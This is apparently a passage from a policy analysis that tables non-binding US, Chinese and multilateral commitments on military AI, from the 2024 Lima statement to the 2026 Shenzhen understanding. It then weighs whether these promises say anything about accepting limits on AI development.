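The table sets out what states have accepted. None of the texts is a treaty.

| Instrument | Who accepted it | What it asks of armed forces | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No method agreed |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | No restraint; communication about incidents | Each side would notice if the other did not answer |
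| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, according to Bessent; China's text omits the military | Human involvement in some or all military decisions | No method agreed |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 countries, without China or Russia | Legal review, oversight, training and testing | Each government judges itself |
| A Coruña principles, 2026 | 35 countries, without the United States or China | Human responsibility, risk assessment and testing | Voluntary sharing, subject to national security |
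| UN weapons mandate, November 2026 | Parties to the 1980 convention | Nothing yet; two more years of drafting | Nothing to check yet |

Domestic exemptions have not stopped governments from discussing military AI with one another. Biden and Xi addressed AI and nuclear weapons shortly after Biden put national-security AI under separate American rules. The political declaration has the support of about 58 states, including many EU members whose military uses of AI are exempt from the AI Act. Negotiators can put military AI on the agenda, as several presidents already have.

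But these promises are about how militaries use AI, apart from some general language about developing it carefully. That is probably because, as in the bargaining example, a military gives up much less by making such promises than it would by accepting a cap on training. The promises are therefore little evidence of whether either country would accept a limit on development.

Political promises such as these sometimes come before binding ones. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The declaration may have helped, but negotiators had been working on those missiles since 1981 and could already count them. In AI, the United States and China have not yet agreed on what they are discussing.

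Officials can also cite a statement at home. Senator Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, which Frudd mentions, would preserve human accountability as American forces adopt AI. The bill has not passed, but its supporters could now argue that it would put into law what Trump told Xi. Nobody in China could use the Shenzhen understanding this way, because the Chinese public has only Xinhua's version.

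Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. They could remove some of the doubt there, without inspections, by publishing the same sentence about military AI in English and Chinese, as Biden's and Xi's officials did after the Lima meeting.
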